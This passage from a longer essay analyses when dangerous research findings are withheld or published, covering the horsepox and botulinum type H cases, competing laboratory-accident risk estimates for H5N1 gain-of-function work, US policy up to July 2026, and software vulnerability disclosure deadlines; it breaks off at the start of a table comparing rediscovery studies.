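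Critics doubted both the benefits and the safety of publishing the horsepox work. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta built the virus with modest funding from Tonix, a company that hoped to turn it into a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. If he is right, b in the formula is close to zero, and even a small increase in the risk of smallpox would favour withholding. Mousepox is a harder case, because some experts think the warning led to better defences.

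### The botulinum toxin that stayed secret

A team at the California Department of Public Health discovered the botulinum toxin whose genetic sequence stayed secret, and in October 2013 reported it as the first new type in more than 40 years. The bacteria that made it came from a baby with botulism, who survived. Botulinum toxin causes paralysis by blocking chemical signals from the nerves. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which then covered seven known types. The team gave mice the new toxin with each of the seven antitoxins, and none neutralised it, so the team named it type H.

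The researchers who discovered a new botulinum toxin published two papers about it in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They proposed leaving out its genetic sequence themselves, the journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, explained in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The journal normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but it made an exception on the understanding that they would release the sequence once somebody had developed an effective antitoxin.

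Fouchier, whose own paper had caused trouble two years earlier, asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. "Why rush now?" he said to the journalist Helen Branswell. Hooper answered that other scientists needed to know the toxin existed. NSABB had originally reasoned the same way about H5N1 when it recommended publishing the warning without the methods.

It is unclear how far the US government was involved. An editorial in the journal described detailed consultations with federal agencies, followed by approval to publish without the sequence. AP reported that Stephen Arnon, who led the research, said federal recommendations had been clear about the risks of publishing the sequence. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that officials had neither seen the manuscripts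 nor recommended withholding anything. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the danger with Arnon without asking him to do anything about it. In that case, the restriction was a private decision by the authors and the journal.

Other botulism researchers soon complained that the Californian laboratory was withholding the bacteria as well as the sequence, so nobody could check its claims. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the strain, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). Its scientists then tested the toxin and found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked against it in mice and in nerve cells.

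The toxin turned out to be a natural hybrid, which Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The part that damages nerves resembled a known toxin, type F, but the larger "handle" that holds it resembled type A. Antibodies against type A worked because the immune system mainly recognises the handle. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's tests, guessed that the Californian team got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin.

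Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. They already knew the CDC's preliminary results, and Maslanka told CIDRAP that those results made the sequence less risky to release. The CDC and its partners at the University of Wisconsin published their full findings in June 2015.

This is the closest biological parallel to a security researcher who withholds the details of a software flaw until a patch is ready. But a security researcher normally gives the software maker the details at once, so that the maker can write the patch. The Californian team withheld the details of its finding from antitoxin researchers, which delayed confirmation of an effective antitoxin, the event that was supposed to end the secrecy. The antitoxin was already in the stockpile but still had to be tested properly. An antitoxin also protects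 less completely than a patch, because it treats people after exposure and doesn't prevent the attack.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, thought the first part of the process had worked, because the authors had recognised the danger themselves and the journal had published a warning without the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the authors could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to determine it again. He suggested that a neutral third party keep such data, or that its release be required by a fixed date, so that researchers could not use security as an excuse to hold back rivals.

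Hooper and David Relman, another NSABB member, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons, although cryptographers had done so in the 1980s. Relman suspected, however, that it had happened fairly often in the life sciences. The known cases may therefore give a misleading picture of how well secrecy works, because most of them became public disputes.

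### How much skill a paper can convey

Supporters of withholding argue that publishing a detailed method saves an attacker from having to work it out. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, made this argument about horsepox and smallpox. Noyce and Evans (2018), who built the horsepox virus, agreed in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method that can assemble horsepox could also construct the smallpox virus. But they concluded from this that guarding the last known smallpox stocks, in Russia and the United States, no longer guarantees that the disease stays eradicated.

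The usual reply is that much of the skill this work takes is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. A cook making puff pastry for the first time often fails even with a complete recipe, because she has never felt when the dough is right. A virologist also learns by experience how to keep cells healthy or notice early that an experiment has gone wrong. In a corrected sentence of *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) wrote that the horsepox paper may give extra help only to "experienced actors", since much of the information was already in the literature. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) also saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return, though he had been the horsepox paper's academic editor.

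The need for tacit knowledge protects against beginners much better than against experts. A state laboratory could hire people with the necessary experience, and a small group might recruit one such person. The protection also weakens as techniques become routine or as companies sell them as a service.

But tacit knowledge also weakens the case for redaction. The WHO group noted that the H5N1 teams had used no novel methods, so knowledgeable scientists could easily work out whatever the editors removed. Beginners could not have carried out the experiments even with the full papers. Redaction would therefore have stopped only people skilled enough to use the missing details but not to reconstruct them. Nobody knows how many such people there are, or how many of them would want to start a pandemic. Their number was probably small for H5N1. It was much larger for type H, because even an expert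 could not have deduced the sequence without the bacteria.

### What defenders lose

Redaction does the most harm when many people around the world need the details. H5N1 was circulating in birds in several countries, and laboratories there would have had to look for the mutations in local samples. The WHO group expected the results to make surveillance more sensitive and perhaps help with vaccines. NSABB's dissenters were right that this was partly a hope, since existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain in real time. But surveillance can improve, and it would improve more slowly if laboratories did not know which mutations to look for.

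Withholding the details could also have reduced the supply of viruses to study. The samples behind both papers had come through a WHO network in which countries share flu viruses. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries receiving these viruses should share the resulting benefits. In March 2012, NSABB's majority worried that international cooperation would suffer if other governments thought the United States was withholding useful health information. A country that sends a dangerous virus abroad and cannot read the resulting research has less reason to send the next one. The formula leaves out this effect because it applies to one paper at a time.

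The delay over type H probably harmed few people directly, if any, because there was only one known patient. But for about a year, doctors and officials who relied on the published papers would have believed that no available treatment worked against the toxin. If there had been an attack during that time, the people responsible for using the stockpiled antitoxin would have had reason to think it useless, even though it could have treated the victims.

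### Too late by the time of submission

By the time NSABB made its first recommendation, Fouchier had announced his result at a conference and newspapers had reported it around the world. The public knew that the experiment had worked, which the board had always wanted to publish, but only the authors, editors, reviewers and officials who had seen the manuscripts knew the details. Opponents of redaction could reasonably say that the secret was out, since it was too late to suppress the idea, but there was still a point in withholding the method.

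Two teams had succeeded independently, which is a better reason to doubt that secrecy would have lasted. It suggests that T, the time until somebody else publishes, was short, at least for well-equipped flu laboratories. The Californian team could keep the type H sequence secret for longer because it controlled the only known source of the toxin, but only until other laboratories had the bacteria and could sequence them.

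Journals are poorly placed to solve these problems because by the time a paper arrives, the virus already exists, the researchers expect credit, and several people know the result. In 2012 NSABB repeated its earlier advice that researchers should identify such risks early, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. Lewis and colleagues likewise think people could have anticipated some of these hazards, perhaps including mousepox, H5N1 and type H, before the results were ready to publish. For H5N1 this would have meant asking whether to do the experiment.

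## Stopping the experiment instead of the paper

Once Fouchier had made his virus, it could escape from his laboratory whether or not *Science* printed the method. If a funder rejects such an experiment at the proposal stage, there is no virus to contain and no method to keep secret. But the funder has to decide before anyone knows what the experiment will produce.

After the journals published both H5N1 papers, the debate shifted to whether such experiments should be done at all. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. NIH was then funding more than 250 projects on these viruses, and the pause affected 18 of them.

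### Expected deaths from one laboratory

The best-known argument for the pause is a calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches an engineered flu virus by the chance that the infection spreads worldwide and by the number of people the pandemic would kill.

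The first input comes from US accident records from 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. The other inputs come from models of how an outbreak spreads, from past flu pandemics, and from the death rate among known human cases of H5N1.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
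| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year**, recomputed | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| As published | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic**, recomputed | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| As published | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year**, recomputed | 1,700 | 1.9 million |
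| As published | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The published figure of 2 million deaths looks like a slip that did not affect the published result of 2,000. The inputs give about 17 million deaths, and 0.01% of that is about 1,700, which is close to the published result. Using 2 million would give only 200. At the high end, the differences are small enough to ignore.

The high estimate is about 700 times the low one, mostly because nobody knows how deadly an engineered virus would be in people, and that input alone varies 60-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby also tried a second accident record, from the NIH institute for infectious diseases, where three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of work. This implies roughly a 1% chance of infection for each full-time worker each year, and an expected 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

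They presented these figures as an illustration for others to correct. They noted that the best laboratories have stronger protections than the average laboratory in the records, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the records come only from the United States, and laboratories in countries with weaker standards might take up the same work.

### Fouchier's reply

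Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, kept the structure of the calculation and disputed nearly every number. He concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to somebody else far less than once in 33 billion years. Converted to laboratory-years, his probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. These steps account for the difference:

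| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus | 4 | He counts fewer than one viral infection |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory | 3.4 | The average in the records was about 34 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | 65% effectiveness against ordinary flu |
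| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing clinical studies |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | It spread less well than human flu in ferrets |

The factors of 10, 100 and 100 together divide the risk by 100,000, while the other five divide it by only about 400. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought the evidence supported a factor of 5 to 8 for the reduction in virus given off by treated staff.

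They also objected to his use of the accident records. By a standard statistical rule, an event that nobody has seen in N years could still have a true rate of up to about 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% in the original estimate. Many of the workers in those records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the estimate again to account for these protections counts some of their benefit twice.

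More fundamentally, Fouchier multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as if they were independent. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If 1 exposure in 20 goes unnoticed and so gets neither protection, the two measures together can reduce the risk at most 20-fold, but Fouchier's factors for them multiply to 500. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

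A laboratory's safeguards also do not protect people in other buildings. In three incidents that the CDC disclosed in 2014, material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. One incident involved a dangerous bird flu virus. The people who receive such a sample may have no vaccine or airtight cabinet.

When a calculation gives a probability this small, the chance that the calculation is wrong matters more than the answer. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong and the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01% a year, the overall risk is at least one in a million a year, about 30,000 times his estimate.

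Fouchier was right, though, that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a proper assessment should make some allowance for this. If we grant him the tenfold reduction for better facilities, and the eightfold reduction that they considered possible for vaccines and drugs, the expected toll would be about 25 to 17,500 deaths a year. That range is a rough illustration, but for a laboratory like his it is more believable than either side's published figures. Even at the lower end, the research would have to save about 25 lives a year to offset the expected deaths.

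### The Gryphon study

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned an independent study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, and NSABB (2016) used it to advise the government. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the firm's eight-month analysis of research on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The firm quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of misuse, and assessed benefits separately. It asked how much riskier work on altered strains was than work on natural strains, which laboratories would continue under any policy.

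*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious. It estimated that a laboratory outbreak of a natural flu strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. If an altered strain were no deadlier than the natural one, accidents would cause an expected 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

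These figures cover the whole country, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's cover a single laboratory, so Gryphon's estimate is considerably lower than theirs. It is still far higher than Fouchier's, since even its low end means one pandemic in 50,000 years. There is reason to be cautious about the absolute numbers, however, because gaps in the data on laboratory accidents led Gryphon to report its accident results as relative risks.

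The study did not settle the argument. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of this research, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that Gryphon mainly discussed risks and never weighed them against the benefits. Casagrande's summary lists benefits as one of the three main tasks, so the complaint is fair only if it means that nobody measured both on the same scale. That would have been hard because the two sides disagreed about whether the main benefits existed.

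### What the experiments are good for

Supporters of the ferret experiments argued, as NSABB's majority had in 2012, that knowing the mutations would improve surveillance and vaccines. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 samples there. They also used mutations of this kind to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu virus.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that acting on a warning does not show that the warning was correct. A mutation can have different effects in different viruses, and the H5N1 mutations did not reliably have the expected effect even in other H5N1 strains. One mutation that experts associated with dangerous flu was absent from most of the viruses behind the 2009 pandemic, which killed at least 100,000 people. Fouchier's own laboratory added it to the pandemic strain and found that it made no difference. An agency that relied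 on this marker before 2009 might have dismissed the pandemic virus, and nobody has yet identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

The experiments proved that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets with only a few mutations, which safer methods could not have done. But several countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the finding had changed anyone's preparations.

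Fouchier's argument that the work is safe also weakens his argument that it is useful. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, for illustration, that only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, and agencies that followed the results would be monitoring the wrong strain three times out of four. Fouchier answered that researchers can learn general principles of transmission from ferrets, much as they learn about immunology from mice, provided that they check the results before applying them to people. This is a good defence of basic research but a weaker reason to expect better surveillance soon.

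He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next pandemic is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. If laboratory and natural pandemics are equally deadly, a laboratory that adds a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic must reduce deaths from natural ones by about 0.3% to break even, and one that adds 0.1% must reduce them by about 3%. Neither target is unreasonable for research that works, so much depends on whether the people doing flu surveillance can use the results at all.

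Lipsitch and Inglesby compared the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as other flu research, treatments, vaccines or surveillance, most of which carry little or no pandemic risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) based the ethical version of this argument on the Nuremberg Code, the postwar rules for medical experiments on people. They read the Code as allowing researchers to put lives at risk only for benefits that outweigh the risk and that they cannot get more safely. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledge that the Code governs research on human subjects but argue that its requirements apply to risky research more generally.

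This comparison is the strongest part of the case against the ferret experiments because it does not depend on the disputed accident rate. If other research would help public health as much, even a small added risk is not worth taking. The argument is weaker against experiments that answer a question no other research can, such as whether a virus could become resistant to the only available drug. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that some of the paused work might be justified.

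### From the funding pause to the 2025 suspension

NSABB recommended ending the pause once the government had a system for reviewing such experiments. The health department ended the pause in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the new review framework covered pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, if those pathogens were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease. The framework excluded natural viruses, whatever their pandemic potential. Funders could still support dangerous experiments if the proposals passed review.

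Outsiders could see little of those reviews. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish each review before the work began and to require approval from senior officials. A 2024 policy then combined this oversight with the older rules on dual-use research of concern.

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 required a replacement for the 2024 policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants. It said that some of the suspended work had long been recognised as essential to public health.

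### The policy of July 2026

The replacement bears the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. As Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one looks at the possible consequences of the research. Work with any biological agent can fall under it if it could have significant negative consequences for society and could lead to one of seven outcomes:

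1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

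A footnote places mirror organisms under the first outcome. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. In this case the government is stopping the work before anyone has made an organism to contain.

The funding rules depend on how likely the outcome is, and on where the work takes place.

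| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it | Prohibited |
| Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes | Allowed after review |
| Involves countries, institutions or people that the government lists as "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Could pose a threat and takes place in another country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

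Fouchier's ferret experiment would probably fall in the first row, since he set out to make H5N1 more transmissible. Many proposals will be harder to place. The policy defines research as having the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It gives no threshold for a "substantial" risk, although whether a risk is substantial determines whether a project is reviewed or refused. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, so even the prohibition leaves some room for judgment.

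Scientists first classify their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. If a project might qualify, a committee of at least five people at their institution helps them assess its risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. The body must include specialists in fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, and must report publicly each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared to be outside the rules. The funding agencies set up this body and government officials can sit on it, although the policy calls it an "independent third-party" body.

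Unlike the 2017 framework, the review requires applicants to submit a plan that changes the experiment so that no dangerous gain of function occurs. The policy states that this is not a plan for doing such work safely. If a project produces a prohibited result anyway, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. By then, as with the mousepox virus, the agent and the knowledge already exist. Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

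Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves one of the listed foreign entities. Scientists may develop software that designs new biological agents and use it to produce designs, but the rules apply once they propose to make one of those agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. The exemption fits oddly with the policy's concern about information hazards, because a design for a dangerous agent could be such a hazard even if nobody builds it. But a ban on computational work would have covered a lot of harmless biology.

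The policy leaves publication largely to the journals, so an editor who receives a finding like Fouchier's is still almost as free to publish it as in 2012. Editors "could consider" reviewing these manuscripts more strictly, and publishers "should consider" setting up procedures for them. Authors must describe their precautions only if the journal asks. The government has more control over the people it funds, because a grant can carry conditions on sharing information. Institutions must also avoid releasing anything that compromises national security.

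### Objections, and what is in force

ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the research they cover would hinder the response to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. Other specialists made similar complaints in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

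The breadth is a problem. Testing whether a virus can develop resistance to a drug may help doctors choose a better one, but it could also produce the third outcome. The requirement of significant harm to society should exclude most routine work, but a cautious university may not want to risk five years of funding on its interpretation of that phrase. Better facilities would reduce accidents, as Segal hopes, but they would not keep a dangerous method out of a published paper.

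Other critics could say that the policy covers too little. Privately funded experiments remain legal, though an institution that also receives federal money for life science must report them to its main funding agency. The policy also doesn't cover laboratories abroad that take no US money. If one of them does the same experiment a year later, the US ban has delayed the knowledge by a year and moved the risk of an accident to a place where American inspectors have no authority.

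The policy did not take full effect on release. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that every project already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The government-wide suspension from 2025 ends only when agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

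A 17 November summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions neither guidance nor a functioning review body. Unless both were in place by December, the 2025 suspension still applied, both to projects the new policy prohibits and to those it would allow after review. Separately, NIH (2026) opened a draft for comment in August that would extend its laboratory biosafety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, including the natural viruses that the gain-of-function rules don't cover.

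## When to disclose a software vulnerability

A funder can prevent a dangerous virus from being created by refusing to pay for the experiment, but a software flaw is already on every computer that runs the program. The next person to find it may be a criminal, though the software's maker can usually fix it. The dispute over software is therefore mainly about who should hear about a flaw first and how long everyone else should wait.

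### One flaw from discovery to installation

Suppose 10,000 online shops run the same software, and a researcher finds that it has the search-box flaw described earlier. The figures in this timeline are invented.

| Day | Event | Who could attack | Shops at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She reports the flaw to the maker | Anyone else who has found it | 10,000 |
| 50 | The maker releases a patch | Also anyone who studies the patch | 10,000, falling as shops install it |
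| 80 | She publishes the details | Also anyone who can build an attack from a description | 3,000 |
| 100 | Somebody adds an exploit to a public tool | Also people with little skill | 2,000 |

Until day 50, the shops are safe only if nobody else has found the flaw. The patch protects every shop that installs it, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. According to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, attackers do this and quickly learn the full details even when the maker and the researcher try to withhold them. The team regards a public fix to open source code as usually equivalent to disclosure. A shop that has not installed the patch by day 60 may therefore be in more danger than it was on day 40.

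Security specialists call the delay between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", which arises when one company's software is part of another company's product. A chip maker may have a fix ready well before a phone manufacturer builds it into an update, and until then the phone's owner has nothing to install.

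### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

Supporters of secrecy want the researcher to tell the software's maker and publish nothing until the maker is ready, which may be never. This keeps the details from attackers who don't already have them. But the maker then has little reason to fix the flaw quickly, and customers can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about.

Under full disclosure, she would publish everything on day 0. Google (2010) gave the main arguments for this: attackers may already be using the flaw, and publication lets users act at once and puts pressure on the maker. The shops could switch off the search box that afternoon, but all 10,000 would be open to attack until they did. Many other flaws have no such workaround.

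Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker first, allows a fixed period for a patch, then publishes whether or not the patch is ready. Researchers have never agreed on the period. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed 120 days. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the initiative cut this in 2022 to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that an earlier patch had failed to fix, because it kept buying the same bugs twice.

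### Project Zero's 90 days

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let software makers choose when to publish a vulnerability. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero then adopted a 90-day deadline, and in February 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers who were about to release a patch.

Software makers mostly met the 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws the team had reported by July 2025 under the rule with the grace period, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It also reports that one company responded 40% faster after seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures come from the team that set the rule, and there is no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But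 if fixes had previously taken more than six months, few makers would have met the deadline by chance.

The team has changed several times when it publishes the details of a patched flaw. Until 2019 it could publish as soon as the maker had fixed the flaw, which gave users no time to install the patch. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which details would stay private for the full 90 days, partly so that makers would not rush out incomplete patches. Willis (2021) replaced this with "90+30", under which the team published the details 30 days after the patch if the maker released it within 90 days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had 7 days instead of 90.

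In July 2025 the team began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. It gave no technical details. The team wanted to shorten the upstream patch gap by warning companies such as phone manufacturers that a fix for a component was coming. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. In Bostrom's terms the announcement could still be an attention hazard, but learning that some flaw exists in a large product barely shortens the search for it.

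Google competes with many of the companies to which its Project Zero team gives disclosure deadlines. Readers raised this in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), and one noted that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. A fixed rule gives the team less room to favour anyone. By its own count, the team had extended the deadline only 10 times in 2,103 cases, most famously for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that took 216 days.

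### Advisories, exploits and Metasploit

The content of a disclosure matters as well as its timing. An advisory names the affected product, rates the danger and tells users what to install. A technical report explains the programmer's mistake. Proof-of-concept code demonstrates the flaw, often just by crashing the program. A working exploit gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

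Metasploit, a free toolkit that the security researcher H. D. Moore started in 2003, packages exploits so that a user can choose one from a list and aim it at a computer. Security staff use it to test their own networks and check that patches work. Intruders can use it too, with far less skill than it takes to write an exploit. Virology has no close equivalent, because so much laboratory skill is hard to put into writing.

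Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code and argues that it rarely helps attackers much. The team usually discloses only one flaw in the chain an attack needs, and an attacker able to build the rest could have found other flaws to use. The code also gives defenders something concrete to test against. This argument is a reasonable defence of partial demonstrations, provided the remaining work is difficult, but it does not justify releasing a finished Metasploit module.

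### How long should the deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software maker that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses when to publish the flaw. A faster patch costs the maker more. Attacks harm customers while they wait for it, but the maker bears only part of that harm, for instance through lost sales, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

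A simplified version shows why. Suppose producing a patch in t days costs K/t, users lose L a day until it arrives, and the maker bears a share λ of their losses. The maker minimises

K/t + λ × L × t

and so releases the patch on day √(K/(λL)). The best day for the maker and users together is √(K/L). If the maker bears a quarter of the losses, it takes twice as long as it should.

Suppose there is now a disclosure deadline. A patch costs $45,000 to produce in 45 days or $22,500 in 90. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $5,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The maker again bears a quarter of the losses.

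| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | $51,000 | $80,000 | $131,000 |

A 45-day deadline is long enough that the threat of publication gets the maker to patch in time, so nobody publishes an unpatched flaw. If the deadline is 30 days, missing it by ten days costs the maker less than meeting it, and the result is worse than having no deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise found that the public body should shorten the secret period to hurry the maker, sometimes so that the patch and the publication coincide. They also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch.

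The threat of disclosure does seem to make software makers release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a secret flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, a public one would have a chance of almost 2.5%, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. The study did not randomize which flaws were disclosed, so flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways.

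Publication also attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records of files on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked which had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such "zero-day" attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks on the same flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

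Supporters of early disclosure can cite this study's 312 days as evidence that attackers may know about a flaw while its victims do not. The later surge in attacks supports the case for withholding, since it suggests that many more people will exploit a flaw once the details are public. But zero-day attackers usually choose a few valuable targets, so the surge starts from a very low base, and attacks that come after a patch succeed only against people who have not installed it. We also can't tell from the study how many of the later attackers learned from the advisory and how many from the patch.

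### Does finding flaws make software safer?

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether people should look for flaws at all. If a program contains thousands of flaws and researchers remove fifty a year, an attacker can use another one. Attackers can also learn from each published fix how to attack users who don't install it. The search is worth this risk only if it noticeably reduces the number of flaws left, or if attackers would have found the same ones. Rescorla examined discovery rates for four operating systems and could not rule out that they stayed constant over time, as they would if the number of remaining flaws were barely shrinking.

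Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with *Milk or Wine*, a study of 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They traced each flaw to the version that introduced it, so that flaws in newly added code would not hide an improvement in the old code. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent, but the improvement was slow. The median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

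Their result shows that the supply of undiscovered flaws can run down in one carefully maintained program, which answers Rescorla's doubt for programs like it. It is weaker evidence about software that changes quickly or has few people checking it. Reports can also become rarer because the remaining flaws are too hard to find with current tools, in which case a better tool would make reports more frequent again.

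### How often two people find the same flaw

The other half of Rescorla's test is rediscovery, which for a software flaw determines T, the time until somebody else has the knowledge anyway. If rediscovery is rare, a government can keep a flaw for its own spying with little risk that criminals will find it, and the software's maker can take its time fixing it. If it is common, somebody else may already be using the flaw in attacks while it is kept secret.

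| | RAND | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Ablon and Bogart (2017), *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* | Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), *Taking Stock* |
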